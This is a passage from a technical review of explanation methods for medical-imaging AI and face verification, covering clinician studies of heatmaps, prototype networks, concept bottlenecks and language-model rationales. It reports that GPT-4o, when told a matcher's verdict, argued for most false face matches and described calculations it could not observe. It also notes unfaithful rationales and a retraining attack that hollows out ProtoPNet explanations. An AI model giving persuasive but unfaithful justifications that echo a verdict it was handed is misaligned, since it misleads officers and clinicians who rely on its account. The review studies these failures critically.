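| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This pattern would be expected if the displays mainly made people more willing to agree with the AI. Written explanations produced the largest overall gain only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the advice was correct and lost a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the two effects would cancel out at an AI accuracy of about 58%.

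The differences between the displays were not statistically significant overall, but when the AI's advice was wrong, the extra harm from written explanations was significant. Heatmaps had almost the same effect as no explanation. Even with help, the public were less accurate than the AI, which was right on 83.3% of the photographs. They would have scored higher by always agreeing with it, but they would then have accepted all its mistakes.

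The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They saw photographs of 34 possible skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses for each. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with it.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation, and that incorrect advice did not mislead them. On average, physicians did gain more with the prediction alone (25.8 points) than with written explanations (17.7 points), but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27). Wrong advice hardly changed physicians' accuracy under any of the four displays, so the results don't show that they resisted it better without an explanation.

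It is also doubtful how much the physicians resisted wrong advice, because accuracy alone cannot show whether a doctor accepted it when a task has many possible answers. A doctor who is right on about one photograph in nine has little accuracy to lose. If she thinks a rash is eczema, the AI suggests psoriasis and the patient has Lyme disease, following the AI does not lower her score.

Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difficulty of the task by also giving it to 320 medical students, and found more "deferential" participants among the students than among the physicians. They defined deferential participants as those who were right only on images that the AI also got right. But someone who would have missed the other images without AI fits that definition too. This probably also explains part of their finding that deferential participants performed worse before they saw any advice.

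The physicians ignored much of the AI's correct advice. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right on only about a third, even after they saw its prediction. Counting all three of their diagnoses, they were right on about 60%. By these figures, under-reliance was a much larger problem than over-reliance.

Both heatmaps and written explanations also made physicians significantly more confident, while the prediction alone did not. With written explanations, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08. This may help them judge when to ask for a second opinion, but the experiment did not test that.

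### Wrong advice on mammograms

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an early test of whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model. They showed hospital clinicians predictions from models they had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy even when heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the chest radiograph.

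A mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had a much more encouraging result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists each read 200 examinations without AI, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The AI rated how suspicious each examination was on a scale like the one radiologists use. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists.

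When radiologists saw the altered rating before making a decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without a heatmap and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with one. When they saw it after a first reading, they wrongly changed their minds in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%) without a heatmap and 31 of 180 (17.2%) with one.

The statistical model estimates a smaller effect from heatmaps than the halving of errors that these figures suggest. In the model, the odds of following an altered rating that appeared first were 0.56 times as high with heatmaps as without them, which would lower a rate of 36% to about 24%. The order of the sessions could also account for some of the improvement, because the heatmaps always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same examinations for the third time and had more experience of the AI.

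The way the researchers created the errors may have made heatmaps look more useful than they are. They changed the ratings after the network had produced them, so if they left the heatmaps unchanged, each one still showed the evidence for the original rating. If the network found little evidence of cancer and the researchers raised its rating, the radiologist would see the higher rating beside an unconvincing heatmap, and the mismatch would be a useful clue. A network's own mistakes may give no such clue. For example, the heatmaps for false flags on chest radiographs looked much like those for correct flags.

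The study gives reason to test heatmaps on a network's real mistakes, with more readers and the conditions in random order. It doesn't show how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice, because half the examinations showed cancer and the error rate was far higher than a hospital would accept.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the AI's advice varied widely between trials. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used an AI that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of patients' arms and hands. Ninety-four radiographers and radiography students each judged up to three of the examinations, first without help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's answer and confidence.

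On the examinations that the AI got right, the radiographers' average accuracy was 49.2% both before and after they saw the heatmap, and rose to 62.6% after they saw the AI's answer. On those it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and to 57.5% after the answer. When an examination showed an abnormality, the heatmap lowered accuracy from about 66% to 58%, a statistically significant drop, and the answer then raised it to 72%. So the radiographers learned something from the answer that they did not get from the heatmap. However, 43% of the participants used a mobile phone, on which a small fracture would be hard to see.

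Expertise also matters, but not in the same way in every trial. In the radiography study, students changed their minds after seeing a heatmap more often than qualified radiographers did (23.5% against 14.3%). In the mammography study, when altered ratings appeared first, the least experienced radiologists followed them in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Heatmaps reduced the figure for the least experienced to 20.0%, but each group had only two radiologists, so one unusual reader could change the pattern. In the online experiment with 220 physicians, boxes had an advantage over typical images for non-radiologists only when the supposed AI's stated confidence was high, and for radiologists only when it was low. Perhaps specialists need a box only for doubtful findings, while non-specialists are unwilling to rely on one unless the AI's confidence is high.

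Several researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. This seems sensible because it records the doctor's independent judgment, but there is little evidence that it improves accuracy. In the skin experiments, more people became deferential when the advice came first. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among physicians who saw written explanations. Yet final accuracy was about the same in either order, for both physicians and the public. In the mammography study, radiologists without heatmaps made errors almost as often when the altered rating came second as when it came first.

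The kind of display probably matters most when it helps the reader find something. A head CT scan has many slices, and a small bleed may appear on only a few, so a mark can draw attention to something the reader would have missed. On a close-up photograph of a mole, the viewer already knows where to look, so a heatmap adds little. This fits the public's results, which differed only slightly between the heatmap and the prediction alone. The neurosurgeons were in a similar position because they had to grade a tumour, not find one.

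This explanation has exceptions. Finding a fracture also involves a search, but the heatmaps made radiographers worse at it, perhaps because the AI was so unreliable. In Rezaeian and colleagues' study, clinicians became less accurate when they saw where the AI had located a breast tumour. A mark can save the reader a search only if it is in the right place, and the reader still has to decide whether the marked area shows disease.

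## Medical models built to give reasons

Rudin proposes using models whose calculations people can follow, rather than trying to explain black boxes. Two designs apply this idea to medical images. A prototype network scores a scan by its resemblance to parts of training images, and a concept bottleneck model makes its diagnosis from a list of named findings. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, write rationales that look similar but may have little to do with how the models reached their answers.

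### Scoring a scan by its resemblance to earlier ones

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet. Its convolutional layers turn an image into a grid with a list of numbers at each position, much as DenseNet-121 does. The network also stores a set of prototypes, which are lists of the same kind. At intervals during training, software replaces each prototype with the closest match from a real training image, so that people can look at the patch it came from. For a new image, the network compares each prototype with every position in the grid, keeps the best match, and adds up the results:

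sₖ = maxᵢⱼ similarity(uᵢⱼ, pₖ)

z = Σₖ wₖ sₖ

Here uᵢⱼ is the list at row i and column j, pₖ is prototype k, wₖ is that prototype's learned weight for the class, and z is the class score. If three prototypes have similarities of 3, 2 and 1 and weights of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the score is 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5. A display can show each prototype beside the part of the scan that matched it, along with its contribution to the score. The network adds up these same contributions to compute the score, so no second method has to estimate them.

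In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) adapted ProtoPNet to estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. They divided weeks 13 to 42 of pregnancy into 13 classes, most of them about two weeks wide, and allowed the classes to share prototypes. The network had 65 prototypes, far too many to show a clinician. After the team removed the small weights and retrained, the four prototypes shown on screen covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%, which still left about a fifth of it not shown.

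Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar each estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images at three stages: unaided, with the model's estimate, and with the estimate plus prototypes and heatmaps. The last stage combined reference images with marked regions, which Prinster and Mahmood (2024) had tested separately on 220 physicians in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*. The average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days with the estimate and to 14.3 days with the explanations, but the second drop was so small that it could easily be chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better by copying it. None was an expert at this exact task, because sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart.

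With the explanations, six participants became more accurate, two of them by 7.1 days, while four became less accurate, two of them by more than 4 days. One of the four lost interest in the algorithm after seeing its explanations and stopped looking at its estimates. Participants who said the explanations had helped tended to improve, but nothing the team knew about participants beforehand predicted who would improve.

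One participant complained that the heatmaps and boxes often bore no relation to the test image. This may reflect a known fault, which is that the network compares patches as lists of numbers, and two patches can have similar lists without looking alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that crafted noise, or even JPEG compression artefacts, can mislead ProtoPNet. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a deliberate attack by someone with full access to a trained network. The attacker retrains the network so that its prototypes come from uninformative images, which makes the displayed explanation meaningless.

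The displayed patch can also be too small. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Prototype Learning* that each position in a deep network's grid depends on a wide, overlapping area of the image. A patch that shows only lung might therefore match because of a chest drain just outside the frame. Removing the matched region would test this, but few researchers run such tests. Of the 101 medical papers Le and colleagues analysed in detail, 26 offered explanations based on image parts or whole cases, and only four checked whether these were faithful.

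Prototypes have a clear advantage for developers, because a model uses the same ones for every image, while a heatmap describes only one image. A developer can look through all 65 prototypes and notice one that shows a text marker or a patch of coloured ink. The developer can then set its weight to zero, as PIP-Net's designers did with their network. This removes the shortcut only if no other prototype carries the same information.

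It is unclear whether prototypes reduce accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues' main results include no comparison with an ordinary network trained on the same scans. Le and colleagues warn that published comparisons often mix the effect of the prototypes with differences in architecture, pretraining and data. They recommend testing each model against the same network without its prototype layer.

### Diagnosing from named findings

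A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes them as a set of concept detectors, g, and a front-end model, h:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = h(ĉ)

The detectors use the image to produce a list of probabilities for named findings, such as an enlarged heart. The front-end model then produces the diagnosis from that list alone. A reader who disagrees with a finding can replace its probability and run the front-end model again.

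Suppose h calculates the score for a collapsed lung as

z = −3 + 5 × (absent lung markings) + 1 × (pleural disease)

If the detectors give 0.20 and 0.60, z is −1.4 and the probability of a collapsed lung is 20%. A radiologist who sees that the lung markings are absent can change 0.20 to 1, which raises z to 2.6 and the probability to 93%. A heatmap doesn't let the radiologist correct the model this way. Anyone contesting the diagnosis can also use the list to find a specific claim to dispute and see how much the diagnosis depends on it.

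Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, reversed the usual direction of h. Their model, XpertCausal, starts from the idea that diseases cause findings. A radiologist specified which of six diagnostic labels could produce which of 11 findings, and training set the strength of each permitted link. The probability of finding k is

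P(finding k) = 1 − (1 − λₖ) Πⱼ (1 − ηⱼₖ)

where the product covers the diseases that are present, ηⱼₖ is the chance that disease j produces the finding, and λₖ is the chance that something else does. If heart failure enlarges the heart with probability 0.7 and other causes do so with probability 0.1, a patient with heart failure has an enlarged heart with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.73.

The model then uses Bayes' rule to work back from findings to diseases. If 20% of patients have heart failure and the heart is enlarged, the probability of heart failure is

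(0.73 × 0.2) / (0.73 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.65

If a radiologist corrects the finding to a heart of normal size, the same calculation gives 0.07.

On chest radiographs from the MIMIC-CXR collection, XpertCausal had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.683 for an ordinary network with the same image-processing architecture, InceptionV3. The comparison favors XpertCausal because its detectors also learned from labels for the 11 findings. Software had extracted both the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports, and some findings, such as "infection" and "pneumonitis", are nearly synonyms for pneumonia. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary network that also learned to predict the findings. The result is better evidence that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy than that a bottleneck improves it. In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a concept layer also preserved the accuracy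 of an ordinary model on ultrasound images similar to its training data.

When Rafferty and colleagues removed the radiologist's restrictions and let the model learn every link from the data, its AUROC dropped to 0.763 and it linked a collapsed lung to the finding "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46. This may be because a report can call the heart unremarkable while describing a collapsed lung. A doctor could spot such a link in a table of 66 numbers, which is an advantage over an ordinary network. But no clinicians have yet tested whether XpertCausal's explanations help them. Rafferty and colleagues only compared the top-ranked findings with those in the reports, and left a formal evaluation by radiologists to future work.

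Most tests of concept correction have been simulations. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), software replaced every wrong finding with the right one, whereas a doctor would first have to notice which findings were wrong. The AUROC for diagnosis rose by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses.

Correcting only some of a model's findings can make its results worse. *TRACE* (2026) describes a concept model that assesses how glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, responds to treatment. When software corrected the findings in random order, correcting more than two gave worse results than correcting none. The findings depend on each other, so correcting a tumour's measurements without updating its percentage growth gives the model contradictory inputs. Correcting the most influential findings first worked much better.

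Concepts can also carry hidden information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the detector for an enlarged heart outputs 0.90 when a chest drain is visible and 0.80 when it is not, and h learns to treat the difference as evidence of a collapsed lung. The doctor sees "enlarged heart" both times and cannot tell that the drain changed the diagnosis. Passing h only a yes or no would block this signal but also discard the detector's uncertainty. Researchers disagree about how serious leakage is. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) cites both *There was never a bottleneck in concept bottleneck models* and *In defense of information leakage in concept-based models*.

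Even without leakage, the detectors are ordinary networks and can learn shortcuts. A detector could report "absent lung markings" because the image contains a chest drain, and the diagnosis would still follow correctly from that finding. Here the doctor can at least compare the finding with the image and correct it.

### Breast ultrasound with the radiologist's own description

In IBUS, a breast ultrasound system, radiologists supply the findings by describing each lesion's shape, margin, orientation and other features in standard terms (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*). The network combines this description with the image, so it is not a strict bottleneck, in which the diagnosis would depend on the description alone.

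Across 14 datasets that supplied no training data, IBUS had an AUROC of 0.824 and outperformed six image-based systems overall. Retraining it without the description of the margin lowered the AUROC to 0.781. In one malignant case, deleting the word "indistinct" cut the predicted probability of cancer by 0.744, so the words do affect the output. But those words come from a radiologist who has already examined the lesion, so part of IBUS's advantage over the other systems is due to the radiologist's work.

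Eight radiologists diagnosed 300 cases unaided. More than two weeks later, they described the lesions and diagnosed them again with IBUS's probability of cancer, its suggested risk grades and a heatmap. Their sensitivity rose from 67.9% to 74.0%, while specificity barely changed (83.0% and 83.6%). IBUS alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 70.8%. Because the radiologists never saw IBUS's predictions without the heatmap, the study cannot show whether the heatmap contributed to the improvement. Describing each lesion systematically may also have helped.

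For one malignant lesion, the heatmap may have done harm. All eight radiologists had first diagnosed the lesion as benign. IBUS correctly classified it as malignant, but seven radiologists thought its heatmap was in the wrong place. Seven kept their benign diagnosis, and one senior radiologist switched to malignant.

The radiologists did not always reject answers that came with a misplaced heatmap, though the heatmap is the obvious explanation in this case. For another malignant lesion, all eight thought the heatmap was in the wrong place, yet all four junior radiologists correctly changed their diagnosis from benign to malignant, and three of them also raised the risk grade. This contradicts Zhong and colleagues' statement that radiologists changed their grades only when they found the heatmap relevant.

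The heatmap's position also didn't show whether IBUS was right. When IBUS mistook a benign lesion for cancer, six of the eight radiologists thought the heatmap was misplaced, and six rightly ignored the answer. All eight thought the heatmap was well placed when IBUS mistook a cancer for a benign lesion. The researchers picked these cases as controversial examples, so the cases can't show how often a heatmap leads radiologists to reject a correct answer.

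### Rationales in words

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, built a typical model that writes its own explanations of chest radiographs. It has two parts:

ŷ = f(x)

t = r(x, ŷ)

The first part predicts a diagnosis ŷ from image features, as an ordinary classifier does. The second part takes those features and the diagnosis and writes a text t. It learned to do this by imitating sentences in which radiologists had linked a diagnosis to its signs. The training did not compare the text with the calculation inside f.

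If a model detects a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it, its written explanation can instead cite absent lung markings near the chest wall, because radiologists often mention these when they report a collapsed lung. That explanation might be true of the patient, but it leaves out the drain that the model relied on. Written explanations of face matches can fail in the same way.

Some language models write their reasoning before their answer. Each word they write becomes input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the answer can still depend on cues that the reasoning leaves out. A tester could look for such cues by editing the image or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

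In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the format of an explanation matters. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which is now an old model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One AI group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning.

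| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

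Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right, but the table gives limited support for this. Radiologists resisted wrong diagnoses much better with step-by-step reasoning than with a list, but no better than with the diagnosis alone. They also followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step reasoning contained errors as when it didn't, which would be odd if they were checking it closely.

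Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked for step-by-step reasoning, instead of 15, and the list put the right diagnosis first in only 13. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the team adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was not statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, although this also removed the cases where AI support made the most difference. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists in the study.

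The explanations reveal little about how GPT-4 used the images. In the example Spitzer and colleagues print, a woman has cancer that has spread from her eye. The step-by-step reasoning cites a mass in the right eye socket and others in the liver, but the case description had already mentioned both, so GPT-4 could have written the same text without the scan.

Kayser and colleagues found that written explanations could be harmful. In their experiment, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest radiographs with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. Participants liked the written explanations best and the heatmaps least. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. When the advice was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2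 percentage points lower with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points lower than with both. In the skin photograph experiment, written explanations also did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Text and heatmaps together helped most when right advice had a medically accurate explanation or wrong advice had a poor one. In those cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. However, three radiologists had rated the advice and explanations beforehand to identify these cases, and a doctor seeing a new patient would not have such ratings.

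## Experiments on explaining face matches

A face verification system outputs the similarity between two embeddings rather than a class score, so a heatmap has to show which regions raised that similarity and which lowered it. The correct map for one photograph depends on the photograph it is compared with, since a woman's eyes may raise her similarity to one candidate and lower it to another.

Methods built for classifiers also rely on assumptions that don't hold for face networks. ProtoPNet compares an image with patches from the classes it was trained on, but most people at a passport gate were not in the training data. Grad-CAM can mark the wrong places in face networks because they don't pool their last feature grid, as Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME*. They also found that in deep face networks the top row of the grid's cells draws on the centre of the face. Stretching the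 grid over the photograph could therefore mark the forehead when the evidence came from lower down.

### Masking, gradients and gradual changes

The most direct approach is to cover parts of a face and compute the similarity again. CorrRISE does this with hundreds of random masks. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation between the pixel's visibility and the similarity score. Pixels with a positive correlation go into a map of similar regions, and those with a negative correlation go into a map of dissimilar ones. Zhang and Günther ran it with 500 masks per pair of faces, with ten black squares in each mask.

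Masking is slow. A related method, xFace, runs the network 2,260 times to produce one map. In tests reported in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025), this took 61 seconds per pair on an ordinary processor. That is too slow for an airport gate but fast enough for an examiner reviewing one disputed match.

Gradient methods are faster. If a and b are the two embeddings, each scaled to length 1, the cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each entry in the lists:

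s = Σᵢ vᵢ, where vᵢ = aᵢbᵢ

A method called FGGB traces every term back to the pixels, which gives one map eᵢ per term, and then combines the maps:

e = Σᵢ (vᵢ − θ) eᵢ

Terms above the threshold θ count as evidence for a match, and terms below it count as evidence against. Positive values of e form the map of similar regions, and negative values form the map of dissimilar regions. In Zhang and Günther's examples, the map of dissimilar regions was largely empty, which they attributed to the choice of θ.

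Their own method, FAME, needs no such threshold. It alters one photograph in 500 tiny steps, each chosen to lower the similarity, and then maps how much each pixel changed. Altering the photograph to raise the similarity instead gives a map of the dissimilar regions. When one person wore a scarf, the first map concentrated on the eyes and forehead, and the second marked the covered mouth.

That result looks sensible, but Zhang and Günther doubt that dissimilar regions can always be defined. Two strangers' faces differ nearly everywhere, and nobody can say which differences a map should highlight. Zhang and Günther therefore scored only the maps of similar regions. A traveller whom the gate has wrongly rejected needs the map of dissimilar regions, which has been tested less.

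### A similarity score built from patches

Ozturk and colleagues took Rudin's advice and changed the matcher instead of explaining it afterwards. Their network, RRFNet, cuts each 112 × 112 face into overlapping patches and turns every patch into its own list of numbers without seeing the rest of the face. One version uses 33 patches of 28 × 28 pixels and the other uses five of 56 × 56. The embedding of the whole face is the average of the patch lists, so the similarity between two faces splits exactly into comparisons between patches:

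s = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ) / (‖Σᵢ aᵢ‖ ‖Σⱼ bⱼ‖)

Here aᵢ is the list for patch i of the first photograph, and bⱼ is the list for patch j of the second. Each photograph has 33 patches, so the numerator has 1,089 terms.

Suppose each face has two patches and each list has two numbers:

a₁ = (4, 1), a₂ = (−1, 3)

b₁ = (1, 3), b₂ = (3, 0)

The lists add up to (3, 4) for the first face and (4, 3) for the second, both of length 5, so the denominator is 25. Comparing a₁ with b₁ contributes 7/25, or 0.28, to the score. The other three comparisons contribute 0.48 (a₁ with b₂), 0.32 (a₂ with b₁) and −0.12 (a₂ with b₂), for a total of 0.96. The first patch of the first face supplies 0.76 of this total and the second supplies 0.20, so a map of these two figures shows the calculation itself, added up by patch.

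Comparing each patch with every patch in the other image matters when the two photographs show the head at different angles. On a benchmark that pairs frontal with profile photographs, a patch's best match was in the same position in the other image only 20% of the time. Even on the benchmarks where positions agreed most often, the figure was about 50%.

The restriction did not make the matcher less accurate. Across seven benchmarks, the version with large patches was right on an average of 95.5% to 95.7% of pairs, depending on how the team trained it. The version with small patches averaged 95.0% to 95.2%, and ArcFace, trained on the same data, averaged 95.1%. This supports Rudin's claim that an interpretable image model need not be worse. However, training time rose from 17 hours to 49 for large patches and 81 for small ones. Searching a million photographs would also require a far lower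 false match rate than accuracy on these benchmark pairs can demonstrate.

RRFNet shows how much each patch contributed to its score, but not which features within the patch were responsible. Each patch still passes through a deep network, so a large contribution from the left eye could reflect the shape of the eyelid, a shadow or a glasses frame. Covering one patch also changes the shares of the others, because the formula's denominator includes all the patches.

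People could easily over-interpret such a map, as a further experiment shows. Ozturk and colleagues trained separate networks on single image patches and found that the central 56 × 56 pixels, a quarter of the image, were enough for an average accuracy of 94.4%. Several parts of a face each carry nearly enough information to identify it, so even if a map attributes a match mostly to the eyes, the two photographs might still have matched with the eyes covered.

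### Insertion and deletion scores for face matches

Researchers compare these maps using the insertion and deletion tests used for classifiers. Ozturk and colleagues recorded the similarity score as they revealed or removed the regions that a map ranked highest. The table gives the average areas under the resulting score curves for genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of news photographs. The xSSAB method uses gradients, and xCos is an earlier matcher that produces its own map.

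| Map | Matcher | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ArcFace | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.11 |
| xSSAB | ArcFace | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.52 |
| xFace | ArcFace | 0.787 | 0.282 | 61 |
| xCos | its own | 0.647 | 0.250 | 0.09 |
| RRFNet, small patches | its own | 0.822 | 0.199 | 0.29 |
| RRFNet, large patches | its own | 0.819 | 0.223 | 0.21 |

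RRFNet has the best scores, as expected if its maps show the real calculation, but the table compares different matchers as well as different maps. RRFNet's similarity might fall faster than ArcFace's whichever pixels are removed, and the table has no row for RRFNet with a random map to rule this out. The clearest finding comes from the three ArcFace maps, because the matcher stays the same. xFace did much better than a random order on both tests, while xSSAB did so only on deletion. Even xFace did no better than chance for some individual pairs.

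Zhang and Günther used a slightly different measure, how often the matcher still gave the right answer at its original threshold. For frontal and profile pairs, insertion scores with their largest network were 85.2% for Grad-CAM, 94.4% for a cell-by-cell variant, 96.1% for CorrRISE and 96.2% for FAME. Only the gap between Grad-CAM and the others is large enough to matter much. On one easy set of undisguised faces, every method scored between 50% and 55% on both tests. The threshold there was probably so strict that removing a few pixels broke the match, in which case the tests could not distinguish good maps from bad ones.

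Both tests measure whether the similarity score depends on the highlighted pixels, not whether the match is correct, so a map of a false match can pass easily. When Ozturk and colleagues examined pairs of different people, the most important regions were usually the nose and eyes, and blurring them sharply lowered the similarity score. Blurring had a similar effect on pairs of the same person. An examiner who saw the eyes and nose highlighted would therefore learn little about whether the system had found the right person.

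In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) devised a test with a known answer. They used software to repaint one feature of a face, such as the nose or eyebrows, so that it counted as a different person. A map then had to show which part of the face made a photograph match the real person and not the repainted one, and the correct answer was the repainted feature. The benchmark has 3,648 sets of three images, from 95 people. The test comes closer to what a police search requires, because an investigator with a list of lookalikes wants to know why the system ranked one above another. However, real lookalikes differ in more than one feature.

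### Looking for demographic bias in maps

Researchers hope these maps will reveal when a matcher works worse for some groups. *Do explanations expose bias?* (Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three networks trained on synthetic faces. The fair network was trained on a balanced set. One biased network's training set showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, and the other's showed light-skinned faces only from the front. Forty people each completed 32 trials in which they compared maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation and chose between two networks.

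Participants chose the fair network over the one with too few poses of dark-skinned faces 52.8% of the time, which is close to guessing (p = 0.36). They chose the network with too few poses of light-skinned faces over the fair one 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not correspond to which network was fair. Each person made many choices, so if the test treated every choice as independent, the evidence that the maps misled people is weaker than the second p-value suggests. Still, neither comparison suggests that the maps helped.

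The result is unsurprising given the kind of bias. A network trained without dark-skinned faces in profile should make more mistakes on them, which shows up in error rates over many pairs. A map of one pair shows which parts of the faces the network relied on, and the fair and biased networks may both have relied on the area around the eyes. Maps were more useful in the smile experiment, where the researchers already knew that the suspicious cue was a necktie.

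Counting false matches and false non-matches separately for each group and pose would reveal the problem without any map. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses this approach in a benchmark of gender and ethnicity bias in language models that compare faces. Maps might still help a developer learn why one group's error rate is high, but Rodrigues and colleagues did not test that, and their participants were not experts.

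### Text from a model that never saw the matcher

Because heatmaps are hard to read, several teams have asked language models to explain matches in words. The simplest way is to give a general-purpose model the two photographs and the matcher's answer. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, now an old model, and AdaFace, a widely used matcher. It used 200 pairs from LFW, half of which AdaFace had got wrong, and varied the question. The table shows how many of the 50 pairs in each row GPT-4o judged correctly.

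| AdaFace's decision | Told AdaFace's verdict and score | Told only a score | Told neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| False match | 6 | 12 | 50 |
| False non-match | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| Correct match | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct non-match | 50 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-4o correctly identified all 50 false matches as different people when it was not told the matcher's answer. But when it was told that AdaFace had found a match and asked why the two faces belonged to the same person, it defended the match in 44 of the 50 cases, often after mentioning differences in eye spacing, jaw width or skin texture. An officer who asked for an explanation in this way would have received a persuasive argument for most of the false matches.

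GPT-4o also described calculations it could not observe. For one false match, it wrote that AdaFace had aligned the eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions. GPT-4o had the photographs and a score, but not AdaFace's weights or embeddings. Some of AdaFace's errors came from background clutter or from software that had cropped the wrong face. Sony and colleagues regard the explanations as valuable because they align well with human analysis of faces. This agreement makes the explanations plausible, but it is no evidence that they are faithful. Daube and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt that they are, because people's judgements of likeness followed the shape of a face, while networks trained on identity kept less information about shape.

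GPT-4o did better as a source of second opinions. Its perfect score with the neutral question probably overstates its accuracy, because LFW is public and GPT-4o may have seen the photographs in training. The team therefore also tested it on 4,000 pairs that were especially hard for AdaFace, taken from a collection that includes surveillance images. GPT-4o was right on 81% of the genuine pairs and 68% of the impostor pairs, counting its refusals to answer as errors. AdaFace had accepted all the impostor pairs, so a second opinion could have caught many false matches. But a second opinion only checks AdaFace's answer and does not explain how AdaFace reached it.

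In *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, Sony, Jain and Ross (2026) examined the text more critically, using 10,000 pairs from the same difficult collection. They gave GPT-4o the scores of six matchers, with and without the matchers' decisions. Adding the decisions raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 98.6% on pairs of different people and from 69.0% to 75.1% on pairs of the same person, but it did not reliably make the explanations better grounded in the photographs. In one correct match between a profile and a frontal view, GPT-4o cited similar ears, eye shape and nose, although the angle made these features impossible to verify. A commercial matcher that gave no explanations was right on over 99.6% of both kinds of pair.

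The team also proposed a way to score explanations. Software turns each text into a list of numbers and estimates how common such a text is among explanations of genuine pairs (P₀) and of impostor pairs (P₁). The score is

Λ / (1 + Λ), where Λ = P₀ / P₁

A text six times as typical of genuine pairs as of impostor pairs scores 6/7, or 0.86. The score measures how strongly the wording suggests a match. It does not check the text against the image, as the researchers acknowledge, so a fluent description of features that neither photograph shows could also score 0.86.

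### Text with access to the matcher

A language model can be connected more closely to the matcher. VerLM, by Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026), writes its text from the embeddings of a face recognition network instead of from the photographs, so it at least starts from the information that a matcher would compare. Its weakness is that it learned to imitate paragraphs that another language model wrote to justify answers it had been given. For each of 79,771 pairs of faces, that other model first described each face separately, then wrote its paragraph from the two descriptions and the correct answer.

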